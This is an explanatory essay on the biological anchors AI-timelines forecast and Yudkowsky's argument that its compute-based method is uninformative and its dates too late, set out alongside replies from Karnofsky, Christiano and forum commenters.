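# The objection that the biological anchors forecast put AGI too late

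## What did the biological anchors report forecast, and how did it get there?

The biological anchors report, Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), forecast when AI would become powerful enough to change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such an AI, using the human brain and the evolution that produced it as reference points. She then estimated when someone would be able to pay for that much computation. Her median date was about 2052, meaning she thought an earlier date and a later one equally likely. In his December 2021 essay "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works", Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the method and argued that its dates were too late.

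Cotra forecast the arrival of transformative AI (TAI), which she defined as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. She pictured this as economic growth rising from about 3% a year to about 30%. Yudkowsky wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. The two could arrive at different times, but Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review by the blogger Scott Alexander, assumes that TAI would probably have to be about as smart as a human, and most people in the dispute use the terms interchangeably. A person's "timeline" is their probability distribution over the date of arrival, and a short timeline is one weighted toward early dates.

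### The people and organisations

Cotra was a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that probably controlled most of the money in AI safety. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where money and effort do the most good. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). On 18 November 2025, it announced that it had changed its name to Coefficient Giving (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and helped to lead Open Philanthropy, became the report's main public defender. He has since moved to the AI company Anthropic (Clearer Thinking). Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley that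 has worried about machines smarter than people for longer than almost anyone. His essays also did much to create the rationalist community, a loose network around the web forum LessWrong whose members care about reasoning well under uncertainty. Many of them took up AI risk early.

Cotra's report grew out of discussions with two technical advisors to Open Philanthropy: Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. She warns that the conclusions are hers and do not represent either man's views. She circulated the report as a work in progress and asked readers not to share its graphs on social media. Even so, Karnofsky, in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, called it the biggest input into his thinking about timelines that did not rest on trusting other people's judgement.

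### From a brain to a training run

Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, and in what year somebody could afford that much. She counted computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. Because the amounts are so large and uncertain, she worked in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

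The report centres on computation partly for historical reasons. In 2022 Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, published a guide to the report called *Grokking Bioanchors*. It points out that many of the methods behind modern AI are decades old and only became competitive once researchers had enough computation to run them at scale. Computation also has a unit, which "data" and "algorithms" lack, and the brain shows that general intelligence is possible with a finite amount of it. A biological anchor is a quantity taken from biology and used to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AGI.

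To estimate the brain's own computation, Cotra relied on a study her colleague Joe Carlsmith had finished a few months earlier, which settled on a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. The brain has something like 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. Each passes a signal about once a second, and a signal does roughly the work of one FLOP, which gives 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the middle of the range.

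Cotra then multiplied this figure by ten because she thought engineers in 2020 built less efficiently than nature. Part of her evidence was a brief survey by Christiano, which found that human technologies tended to use ten to a thousand times as much energy as their natural counterparts. She also compared AI systems with animals of similar computing power. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, runs on about as much computation as a honeybee, and Cotra judged the two about equally impressive. Astral Codex Ten found this comparison unclear, since bees do not play StarCraft. With the tenfold increase, a transformative model would need 10¹⁶ FLOP for each "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much information as a person does in one second.

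In 2020 a supercomputer in Japan could already perform 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, so the obstacle was training a brain-sized AI, not running one. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training means adjusting them over an enormous number of examples. Training therefore takes far more computation than running the network for a moment. To estimate how much more, Cotra needed the number of parameters, which she inferred from the ratio of parameters to running computation in existing networks. That gave about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly below the number of synapses in a brain. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had about 10¹¹.

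Her formula for the cost of training has three factors:

training FLOP = F × H × (K × Pᵅ)

Here F is the computation per subjective second, P is the number of parameters, and the bracketed term is the number of data points the model must see. The constants K and α come from experience with existing networks. Cotra took α to be around 0.8, so the data needed grows almost in proportion to the model's size. H is the "effective horizon length", the number of subjective seconds that make up one data point.

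Cotra applies the formula to a hypothetical model that can pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. In her example, the model needs 3 billion parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, which puts it between a bee and a mouse, and each data point is an hour of play, or 3,600 seconds. With K at 1,700, training would take about 65 billion such hours and about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or some $200 million at 2020 prices. Cotra found it unsurprising that nobody had spent this much on a machine for learning video games.

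### The horizon

Cotra worried most about H, the quantity in her forecast that measures how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made an AI model better or worse. Astral Codex Ten gives the examples of a slot machine, where the answer comes in a second, and a new company, where it may take ten years. Cotra thought any value from one second to several years was plausible for a transformative model. That range spans more than seven orders of magnitude, and the cost varies in proportion to H.

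Cotra's case for a long horizon starts from how slowly machines learned. AlphaStar needed 400,000 subjective years of StarCraft, while a professional human player needs a few. A model that could take over arbitrary jobs, or do the hardest parts of scientific research, would have to pick up new skills about as efficiently as people do, and Cotra doubted that anyone would write a training procedure that good by hand. She thought it more likely that ordinary training would have to produce a model with its own, better way of learning, which researchers call meta-learning. Natural selection produced efficient learning in animals over hundreds of millions of generations, each lasting months or years. If training also needs months or years to tell a good learner from a slightly worse one, each data point must be that long.

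Cotra lists several ways a model might learn long tasks without training over long horizons. People can reward behaviour that they expect to help later, as parents do with homework and tooth-brushing, so the model gets feedback immediately. A long decision can break down into short reasoning steps that the model learns separately. Some skills learned on short tasks also carry over to longer ones. For example, a network that has learned the rules of arithmetic should manage longer sums than it saw in training. OpenAI's program for the game Dota trained with a horizon of about two minutes, although a match lasts about twenty, and it beat strong human players largely because it handled fast fights well.

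Nobody knows how these considerations combine. In one toy calculation, Cotra assumed that a fixed fraction of the training data went to the skills with the shortest horizons, the same fraction of what remained to the next shortest, and so on. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if that fraction is 0.8 and 4.4 years if it is 0.2. She reported that differing intuitions on this point seemed to explain much of the disagreement about timelines among the people she had talked to.

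The report divides the range of horizon lengths into three bands, each with its own neural-network anchor: short (1 to 1,000 seconds), medium (1,000 to 1 million seconds, the upper end being about a week and a half), and long (1 million to 1 billion seconds, the upper end being about 32 years).

### The other anchors

Three further anchors take a different route from biology to a training cost.

The lifetime anchor treats the computation a brain does while growing up as its training run. A brain doing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, from birth to about age 32, performs 10²⁴ FLOP. Training AlphaStar had already used about a tenth of that. Cotra thought the raw figure was far too low, because existing models needed much more data than any child gets (GPT-3 was trained on the equivalent of about a hundred human lifetimes of reading) and because babies may be born with useful expectations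 from evolution. She raised the estimate, "somewhat arbitrarily" in her words, by three orders of magnitude.

For the genome anchor, Cotra kept the brain's running speed but cut the parameters to about 7.5 × 10⁸, the number of bytes in the human genome, and set the length of each data point at one to 32 years. The anchor is based on the idea that evolution searched among compact recipes for brains and that researchers might do the same. She doubted that anyone could design such a recipe soon, and found the number more useful as a hint about how much of a network's training needs a long horizon.

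The evolution anchor estimates the total computation done by every nervous system since the first neurons. Cotra multiplied 10¹⁶ seconds by about 10²¹ creatures alive at a time and 10⁴ FLOP per second per creature, which gives 10⁴¹ FLOP. The calculation treats the average ancestor as a nematode, a tiny worm. Cotra saw ways engineers could improve on natural selection, such as using smaller populations and a less noisy test of fitness, but she did not adjust the figure for them. She had spent the least time on this anchor, and she thought the omission might offset things she had failed to count.

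Before combining the anchors, Cotra also ruled out every training requirement below 10²³ FLOP, AlphaStar's level, and lowered the probability of those between 10²³ and 10²⁷. She reasoned that if a transformative model were cheap to train, some company should have trained one already, or at least made a lot of money while working toward it. This adjustment removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's. By itself, removing probability from the low end can only make the forecast later.

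The table lists the anchors in order of training compute. The round figures come from Astral Codex Ten and are the ones people usually quote. Cotra's own medians are higher in most rows. For the three neural network anchors, the round figures correspond to the bottom of each horizon band, while her medians are nearer the middle. For the lifetime anchor, the difference comes from her adjustments.

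| Anchor | What it takes from biology | Round figure (FLOP) | Cotra's median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to about 32 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | The brain's running speed | 10³⁰ | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | The brain's running speed and the genome's size | 10³³ | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The brain's running speed | 10³³ | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
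| Neural network, long horizon | The brain's running speed | 10³⁶ | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these amounts suffices | | | | 10% |

Cotra says the weights are judgements that depend on intuitions, which may differ from person to person. She started with the largest anchor and gave a 90% probability that evolution's amount of computation, or less, would be enough for transformative AI with the methods of 2020. She could respect an estimate of 75% but could not see how to defend 50% or lower. She put the probability that the long-horizon network's computation, or less, would be enough at 80%, and called that anchor a "naive default" that erred on the cautious side. The medium horizon got the largest single share because she thought shortcuts were more likely to shorten the horizon by two or three orders of magnitude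 than by five or six. The last 10% covers the possibility that even 10⁴¹ FLOP would not be enough, in which case she assumed transformative AI would not arrive before 2100.

### When somebody can pay

Three trends bring the requirement and the budget together.

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The best measurement available to Cotra came from Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who found that the computation needed to train an image classifier to a given standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. For most anchors, she assumed a slower halving time of two to three years, because image recognition is better defined than general intelligence and researchers could more easily check their progress on it. She also capped the total gain, at between two orders of magnitude for the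 lifetime anchor and five for the evolution anchor. These assumptions describe improvements to the methods that existed in 2020, and the model has no separate term for a paradigm shift, a change to a different kind of AI method.

Computation was also getting cheaper. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, though Cotra thought this figure a little generous even for a well-run project. She assumed the price would halve every 2.5 years and level off after falling by about six orders of magnitude. It had recently been halving only every three or four years, but she expected new chips to restore the older trend.

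The last factor is willingness to spend. AlphaStar had cost around $1 million. Cotra extrapolated the steep rise in budgets to a $1 billion training run by 2025, then assumed that spending would double every two years until it reached 1% of the output of the world's largest economy. The Manhattan Project took about half a per cent of American output at its height, so this would be a large but not unheard-of commitment. Cotra multiplied dollars by FLOP per dollar and by the gain from better algorithms to get "effective compute", which has to reach the requirement.

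A simplified version of the calculation starts with a requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP, a little above the medium-horizon median. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, the run would have cost $10¹⁸ (a million trillion dollars) in 2020, many times the output of the whole world. If falling compute prices and better algorithms each halve the cost every 2.5 years, together they halve it every 15 months. That makes nearly 21 halvings by 2046, a factor of about two million, which brings the cost down to roughly half a trillion dollars. One per cent of American output was about $0.2 trillion in 2020 and, with growth of 3% a year, would reach some $0.45 trillion in 2046, so the two amounts become equal at about that time.

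The full model's median is six years later than the simple version's, and roughly half of the difference comes from the 10% of cases in which no anchor works. Those cases never yield a date, so the median is the year by which the anchors have contributed 50 of a possible 90 percentage points. Without those cases, it would be about 2049. The full model's limits on algorithmic progress also delay the date. In the simple version, algorithms cut the compute requirement more than a thousandfold by 2046, slightly more than Cotra allowed the medium-horizon anchor for the whole century.

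The last step is to average over anchors whose compute requirements are very far apart. On Cotra's assumptions about prices and spending, the largest affordable run in 2052 would be about 4 × 10³² FLOP. With algorithmic progress, that is enough to meet the typical requirement under the lifetime, short-horizon, genome and medium-horizon anchors, which together carry 65 percentage points of the weight. It is far too little for the evolution anchor, and less than a tenth of the typical long-horizon requirement. But each anchor is a distribution many orders of magnitude wide, so a substantial part of those 65 points is still out of reach in 2052, and a small part of the long-horizon weight is within reach.

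Epoch AI gives the resulting probabilities as about 8% before 2030, 10% by 2031, 47% before 2050, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. The curve can never pass 90%, and the most expensive requirements are still unaffordable in 2100. Cotra rounded her median to 2050 to avoid seeming too precise. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds a probability of 15% by 2036 and notes that she brought her median forward to 2040 two years after the report.

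These are the dates at which one way of building TAI, training a single enormous model, becomes affordable. Karnofsky's main complaint about Yudkowsky's essay was that it attacked assumptions about how TAI would be developed that the report explicitly does not make. Cotra thought that a collection of interacting systems might well come first. This is one reason to read her median as a soft upper bound, meaning that TAI will probably, but not certainly, arrive earlier. She also had reasons to think it might arrive later, and she treated the median as a central estimate.

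The median also moves less than the uncertainty in the inputs might suggest. Astral Codex Ten changed several inputs in the spreadsheet Cotra published with the report: more weight on the lifetime anchor and none on the genome anchor, a spending limit of 0.1% of output instead of 1%, slower economic growth, a slower fall in prices and faster algorithmic progress. The median went from 2052 to about 2065. But some of these changes shift the median in opposite directions, so the test reveals little about what happens when all the errors shift it the same way.

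The trends in prices, algorithms and spending left the most room for that possibility. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that, by her own account, Cotra spent relatively little time on them and most of her time on the requirement for 2020. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective in Astral Codex Ten, cites an analysis that found she had underestimated the growth of effective compute.

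## Does the computation used by brains or evolution tell us when AGI will arrive?

Yudkowsky's main objection would apply even if Cotra had chosen better values for her inputs. He thinks we can learn almost nothing about when AGI will arrive from the amount of computation in a brain or in the whole of evolution. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* is an imaginary dialogue in which he argues with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 forecast strong AI for about 2010, with someone on the internet who has added up evolution's computation, and with OpenPhil, a character who defends Cotra's report. He gives all of them nearly the same answer. He tells Moravec that, for all he knows, AGI might well arrive in 2010, but that the reasoning behind the date would still be unsound.

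### What sets the date

According to Yudkowsky, the date of AGI depends on how much computing hardware people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much hardware an AGI needs at each level of knowledge. Hardware is easy to plot. Moravec expected a supercomputer capable of 10 trillion operations per second by about 2010, and one arrived in 2008. But nobody has a comparable graph of knowledge, and Yudkowsky thinks counting scientific papers would be a silly substitute. Nobody knows how much hardware a given amount of knowledge saves, either. He argues that not knowing even one of these quantities is enough to ruin the forecast.

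He illustrates this with a joke, "Moore's Law of Mad Science", which holds that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to date the end of the world, because nobody knows what the minimum IQ is today. Like the 18 months in the joke, Cotra's trends in prices and budgets give only a rate, in her case how fast the available computation is growing. She also needs to know how much computation AGI would have required in 2020, and she based that estimate on biology. Her term for algorithmic progress allows for growing knowledge, but it only scales down the 2020 requirement, so any error in that requirement carries through to the date.

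Yudkowsky accepts that this kind of reasoning supports one forecast, and he is confident that AGI will arrive eventually. The amount of hardware an AGI needs must fall as knowledge accumulates, while the amount people have keeps rising, so people will eventually have enough. He would need to know both amounts to say when. He compares Moravec to someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because it is easier to see there.

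In the dialogue, Moravec reasonably replies that evolution had no foresight and still produced general intelligence on the brain's hardware, so engineers with as much hardware should produce it too before long. Yudkowsky answers that, by the same reasoning, the supercomputers of 1988 should have come closer to matching a spider's agility and eyesight.

He also thinks the number of operations in a brain depends heavily on the parts it is made of. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to do an enormous number of things at once. A chip can do a billion things in sequence each second. Fast steps in sequence can imitate slow steps in parallel, but the reverse is not generally true, so a chip could do some jobs with far fewer operations than a brain needs.

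### Twenty watts

Yudkowsky argues that matching the brain's computation is no better a way to predict when AGI will arrive than matching its power consumption. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but it would be absurd to predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know that brains and computers use energy differently. Neurons burn fuel from food to pump ions across their membranes, while chips switch electric currents on and off. Yudkowsky argues that an AGI will also use computation very differently from a brain.

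He argues that the comparison of computation seems more sensible only because people know so little about computation. Someone who understood in detail how brains and future AGIs use it would see the differences and give up the comparison. A person who can predict that learning more would change their mind in a particular direction should change it now.

Yudkowsky sums up the mistake with the saying "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock". Not knowing the shape of a key or a lock is no reason to think that they fit. Suppose a forecaster is very unsure how much computation a brain does and how much an AGI will need, and a neuroscientist then shows that the brain does 10¹⁵ operations per second and not 10¹³. This should change the forecaster's estimate for AGI only if there is some reason to think the two quantities are correlated. Yudkowsky sees no such reason, so even a perfect measurement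 of the brain's computation would leave him as unsure as before about how much AGI will need.

Yudkowsky argues that combining several estimates does not help. "Doing a fundamentally wrong thing in several different ways will not save you," he writes, though a forecaster who spreads bets widely enough may be right by coincidence. Averaging can cancel errors when each estimate is roughly right and the errors are independent. Cotra instead treated her anchors as rival hypotheses and gave each a probability, which only works if the hypotheses are worth considering. Five of her six anchors, with 80 of the 90 percentage points she gave them, start from an estimate of how fast a brain computes. If that number is irrelevant to AGI, all five fail together. Yudkowsky adds that a long report full of alternative calculations probably makes readers trust the answer more, when the right conclusion was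 to throw the calculation out and start again.

### When power would be a good yardstick

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky describes a world in which he would take a forecast based on power seriously. There would have to be:

- a way to measure the power that goes into useful computing, leaving out waste
- a systematic improvement in AI performance as that power increased
- machines that had only recently come within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's power
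- AI systems just starting to succeed at tasks such as vision and speech recognition, which probably mattered in evolution and which nobody had managed to write down as explicit rules
- insect-like abilities in AI systems that used about as much power as an insect
- no better measure with the same properties

Karnofsky thinks computation has these properties. He sees more computation as the main use for extra power, so a forecaster might as well count computation directly. He also thinks human scientists are more likely to come near the brain's efficiency in using computation, which depends on software, than its efficiency in using power, which depends on hardware. He offers this as a starting assumption, without much evidence. Even in the imagined world, he would treat the power-based forecast as one input rather than adopt its probabilities wholesale.

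This is a good answer to the 20-watt argument. People could supply 20 watts long before they could build a computer, so a shortage of power on that scale never held AI back. Even if computers waste power, it hardly matters. A commenter on *no human brains are not much more efficient than computers* points out that if a machine used 10,000 times as much power as a brain, its electricity would still cost less than the local minimum wage. Computation was scarce in 2020, and AI systems improved when they got more of it. The 2026 retrospective in Astral Codex Ten finds that they continued to improve this way, and attributes the improvement since 2020 to the construction of giant data centres.

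But computation can drive progress even if the amount a brain uses isn't special. Most of Karnofsky's conditions concern whether computation is worth tracking. Only the ones about vision, speech and insects link the abilities of machines to those of animals that use similar amounts of computation, and the evidence for them is weak. For example, Cotra compares AlphaStar with a honeybee based on her impression of how clever each one is.

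Astral Codex Ten tests the analogy with a different absurd forecast, in which a Victorian scientist tries to predict when people will build ships that travel through space. The Moon travels through space, so he works out when ships will be as big as the Moon. Ship lengths are doubling every 18 years, so using a loose figure for the Moon's size, he gets 2052, the same year as Cotra's forecast. His mistake is tracking size when the obstacle is that nobody understands rockets.

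The same review explains that computation is a better choice than size because enough of it can make up for not knowing what you are doing. For example, someone who doesn't know how to play Go well could, in principle, have a computer check every possible game, and someone who doesn't know how to design a mind could rerun evolution. So with enough computation, even people who know very little could build AGI, though the amount needed may be far more than anyone could ever obtain.

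A comparison with biology has also given roughly the right date in at least one case, the invention of the aeroplane. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo guessed that people had learned to fly soon after engines matched the muscles of birds in power for their weight. A research assistant then collected figures for engines from the years before the first aeroplanes, and they fitted the guess. The comparison worked even though aeroplanes, with propellers and fixed wings, use power very differently from birds. Kokotajlo explains that a more powerful engine makes the design problem easier, because cruder designs will fly. On this account, aeroplanes arrived in that decade because engines had become powerful enough, though the Wright brothers' insights and experiments explain why they were first.

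Kokotajlo calls this weak evidence and wants other inventions checked in the same way. He also chose which measure to compare long after aeroplanes were invented. He suspects that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that a flying machine must match a bird's energy efficiency, which aeroplanes never needed to do. The case shows that a comparison of resources can succeed even when nature and engineers use the resource differently, but it doesn't help anyone choose the right resource in advance.

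### Whether people search better than evolution

Yudkowsky is especially dismissive of the evolution anchor. He remembers the internet commenter's figure as about 10⁴³ operations, and says it would be irrelevant however carefully someone calculated it. Karnofsky finds this hard to understand. He agrees that people might reasonably reject the number as a median, but thinks humans can use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did. If so, the amount evolution used should be enough for us to build AGI.

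Adam Shimi, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments on Karnofsky's reply. He read Yudkowsky as saying that evolution and human research search for intelligence in fundamentally different ways. People have insights and build on them, which evolution cannot do, and the two searches may not even explore the same kinds of design. Shimi thought defenders of the anchors needed to show that the computation used by one search is a guide to how much the other needs, and that Karnofsky had simply assumed this. Another commenter replied that the searches are connected because AI researchers study the brain and copy parts of it.

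Karnofsky answered that evolution is a minor part of Cotra's report, which mainly uses it as an upper bound. Even if two processes are very different, it can be reasonable to guess that one will need no more computation than the other. He admitted that the comparison is loose and depends on intuitions that not everyone shares.

Karnofsky has the stronger argument, because an upper bound only requires that people search no worse than evolution, and on Shimi's reading Yudkowsky argues that they should search better. Shimi also expected Yudkowsky to agree that enough computation to simulate all of evolution would be enough for AGI. But Shimi doubted that this helps predict when AGI will arrive, since the amount of computation is so large and nobody knows how detailed the simulation would have to be. Cotra, for instance, counted only the computation inside nervous systems and left out the animals'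 environment. Karnofsky replied that even this anchor implies about a 50% chance of transformative AI this century.

*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* recalculates the figure, giving an upper bound of 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP based on the calories animals consumed and 6 × 10⁴⁰ based on the energy their brains used, both close to Cotra's 10⁴¹. A third method, based on the least energy that physics allows for a computation, gives a bound four to six orders of magnitude higher. These recalculations don't answer Yudkowsky's objection, which would apply equally to an exact count.

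### How much the brain's number narrows the date

One commenter on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* defended the anchors by arguing that, to get from the brain's computation to the computation AGI needs, a forecaster has to multiply by a ratio that reflects how efficiently engineers use computation compared with nature. Nobody knows this ratio, and it changes over time, but a forecaster can still put a probability distribution on it. The rest of the dispute depends on how wide that distribution should be.

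In the simplified version of Cotra's calculation, cheaper chips and better algorithms together cut the cost of training tenfold about every four years. An estimate of the brain's computation would be useful if people knew the ratio to within three orders of magnitude, because they would then know the date to within about 12 years. But the lifetime and evolution anchors are 17 orders of magnitude apart, which corresponds to about 70 years. A character in the dialogue suggests that AGI is unlikely while the best supercomputers do ten million operations per second, and likely by the time they do ten quintillion. Yudkowsky answers that a range of 12 orders of magnitude could easily contain the truth by coincidence.

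Christiano's survey of nature and technology is some evidence for a narrow range. Astral Codex Ten's review concludes from it that nature usually outperforms engineers by a finite amount, often a few orders of magnitude, which a forecaster can add to the error bars. But the review notes that his estimates span five orders of magnitude, or about 20 years at the rate above, and that they depend on when the comparison is made. Solar panels were far worse than nature a few decades ago and may be better a few decades from now. The survey is also more informative about energy than about algorithms.

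Carl Shulman, a researcher with links to both Open Philanthropy and MIRI, offered a better reason in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. He pointed out that computation had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the human effort going into AI had grown by only a few. More computation lets researchers run more experiments, and it makes methods attractive that would be useless on a smaller machine. If he is right, growth in knowledge depends partly on growth in hardware, so the growth of computation, which has been charted, gives some information about the growth of knowledge, which has not.

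The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy reasoned that if people always found good algorithms soon after they had the computation to run them, they should match biology by the time they have as much computation as biology used, or sooner if biology's algorithms were poor. She saw that this argument could justify the lifetime anchor, which gives early dates, or the evolution anchor, which gives late ones, but not the three neural network anchors, to which Cotra gave 65 of her 90 points. Those three rely on how much data the training methods of 2020 needed, and a future method might need a completely different amount.

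Moravec and Cotra roughly agreed about how much computation the brain does. He estimated 10¹³ operations per second, and she estimated 10¹⁵ before adjusting for engineering. But Moravec wrote when most AI programs needed little or no training, so he assumed that a computer as fast as a brain would soon be as intelligent. Cotra wrote when training a model took far more computation than running it. Yudkowsky estimates that her approach needs ten trillion times the computation of the single brain that earlier forecasters used as their anchor. Nearly all of that increase comes from a change in AI methods, and none of it from new knowledge of biology.

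So Yudkowsky goes too far when he says that estimates of the brain's computation should have no influence. His stronger premise is that nobody knows how much hardware an AGI needs at a given level of knowledge, which remains a problem for forecasts that leave out biology. Kokotajlo said in the comments that he enters his own distribution for the computation required, based only partly on the six anchors. Shimi replied that this distribution still needed evidence.

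### An alternative to compare it with

Christiano, who had advised Cotra on the report, thought that anyone who says a forecasting method has never worked should compare it with another method. He had only skimmed *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, but past forecasts based on biology seemed to him to have done relatively well against the alternatives. He was willing to change his mind if someone showed him a method that would have worked better. Without such an example, he said, the points about method might be sound, but the title, which calls biological anchors "the trick that never works", was mostly misleading.

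Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that the essay does try to point toward another way of forecasting, though it doesn't fully succeed. He had talked to several superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, and found that their methods are complicated and hard to explain. Often they can only advise paying attention to certain factors and building a model of them. Habryka had still learned a lot from hearing them say that some method doesn't work, and he thought Yudkowsky had offered at least as much guidance as they usually do. Christiano accepted that a critic need not be able to describe the better method precisely. He objected to the claim of a historical record of failure, which is hard to support without saying what the record is worse than.

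The demand for an alternative does not weaken the argument about keys and locks, since a person can spot a bad inference without having a good one to replace it. The demand matters more for planning, because Open Philanthropy had to decide how to spend its money, and any decision about long-term and short-term research implies some view of when AGI will arrive. Yudkowsky has the OpenPhil character make this point, and he agrees that people's plans imply probabilities whether they like it or not. He advises admitting that these probabilities are intuitive, not expecting them to be very good, and adopting plans that do not depend on more than two years' warning. He declined to name his own median year, conceding only that his behaviour seemed to imply one well before 2050, so nobody can compare the accuracy of his intuitions with that of Cotra's curve in any detail.

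## Why would the forecast be too late rather than merely unreliable?

Yudkowsky says both that Cotra's calculation carries no information about the date of AGI and that the date it gives is too late. An uninformative estimate could miss in either direction, so the second claim needs a further reason. Yudkowsky offers one in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, where he calls the internet commenter's figure for evolution a "directional overestimate", meaning that people could have seen in advance that it was more likely to be too high than too low. He thinks much the same of Cotra's figures.

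### The cheapest route

Yudkowsky points out that people rarely lose technical knowledge. As he puts it, "knowledge is a ratchet that usually only turns one way". Researchers may discover a cheaper way to build an AGI, but they will rarely lose the methods they already have. So a forecaster who works out when the best method of 2020 will become affordable is assuming that nobody will find a better one first. Yudkowsky thinks three decades of intensive research leave plenty of time for a large change of method.

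Yudkowsky's main example is the evolution figure, the enormous amount of computation it would take to rerun evolution on a computer. The idea appealed to people mostly because it required no understanding of how to design a mind. Yudkowsky remembers dismissing the number as ridiculous in about 2006. He did not foresee that AI researchers would settle on gradient descent, which trains a network by repeatedly adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors. He says hardly anyone could have predicted that, but he could expect a better method without knowing which one it would be.

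He thinks Cotra repeated the commenter's mistake with a newer method. She estimated the cost of training a brain-sized network by gradient descent, but he expects the people who build AGI to do something else. One candidate he mentioned is "mixture-of-experts", which trains smaller networks in pieces and combines them, and might avoid the expense of training a whole brain-sized model at once. He doubted that it would lead anywhere, and added that he would have kept quiet about it if he had thought it promising, because he doesn't want to bring AGI closer.

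Developers also have a motive to look for cheaper methods. Yudkowsky compares them to shoppers, who buy where goods cost least and arrive soonest. A forecaster estimates the cost of one method while the whole industry looks for others, and some researchers may already know of a better one that they haven't published.

Suppose Cotra's route to AGI becomes affordable in year T₁, and other routes, most of them unknown today, become affordable in years T₂, T₃ and so on. AGI becomes affordable in the earliest of these years, so the other routes can make the date earlier than T₁ but not later. This holds whatever the other routes are, but only if Cotra's route works. If a brain-sized network trained her way would never become an AGI, there is no T₁ to limit how late AGI could become affordable.

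Yudkowsky also describes progress in methods as a shift from one biological anchor towards another. In 1960, he suggests, people knew so little that their quickest way to get an AGI from an unlimited computer would have been to rerun evolution, which would have taken 10⁴³ operations. Gradient descent cut that by about ten orders of magnitude. He expects further knowledge to bring the number of operations closer to Moravec's anchor, the computation of a single brain.

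Kokotajlo replied in the comments that Cotra's model already works like this, because most of its probability lies between two such anchors and shifts toward the one requiring less compute as algorithms improve. Yudkowsky's illustration also doesn't imply a much faster rate than hers. If the compute required fell by ten orders of magnitude at a steady rate between 1960 and 2021, it halved about every 22 months. Cotra assumed two to three years for most of her anchors. Over 30 years, the difference comes to between half an order of magnitude and two, which would move her date by roughly two to eight years. Yudkowsky's numbers are only illustrative, but they show that an error can be modest even when its direction is clear. A much larger correction would need a sudden fall in the compute required, which a new paradigm might bring.

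### The objection Yudkowsky wrote for his opponent

The OpenPhil character asks what this reasoning would have implied for Moravec's forecast in 1988. If we should expect engineers to find a method that needs less computation than biology's, Yudkowsky should have told Moravec to expect AGI before 2010. Yudkowsky did think along these lines as a teenager, and he once had a T-shirt at a science fiction convention that read "Singularity 2005". "Singularity" is a common name for the moment when machines overtake human intelligence.

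Yudkowsky gives this criticism some weight. In response, he distinguishes the least computation an AGI could need from the amount it would need given what people know in a particular year. He still thinks Moravec's figure for the brain's computation was too high as an estimate of the minimum. He also thinks it had almost no bearing on what people could build by 2010, so the right answer in 1988 was "I don't know".

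This reply points to a real difference between the two forecasts. Moravec's figure did not estimate the computation needed by any method people knew how to carry out, so there was no known method that growing knowledge could make more efficient. AI methods went on to use far more computation than he expected. Yudkowsky explains that training enormous networks takes a lot of computation but spares programmers labour and, above all, the need to understand what they are building. Cotra's figure was at least meant to estimate the computation a known method would need. The argument that people will find methods needing less computation therefore applies better to her forecast than to Moravec's, provided that the known method works.

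The OpenPhil character in Yudkowsky's dialogue suggests that the calculation at least gives a soft upper bound on the computation an AGI needs. Yudkowsky replies that this assumes the architecture can produce human-level intelligence at all, which he thinks is "probably false". He mostly expected that a network like GPT-3, scaled to the size of a brain and trained with 2021 techniques, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level.

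His opponent then points out that he can't have it both ways:

- If Cotra's method or something close to it would work at about the cost she estimates, then her forecast is a soft upper bound, and cheaper methods will probably make AGI arrive sooner. The forecast is too late, but it does carry information.
- If the method wouldn't work, or would cost far more than she allows, then her forecast is not a soft upper bound. But then nobody can say from the calculation alone that it is too late, because the true cost could be higher.

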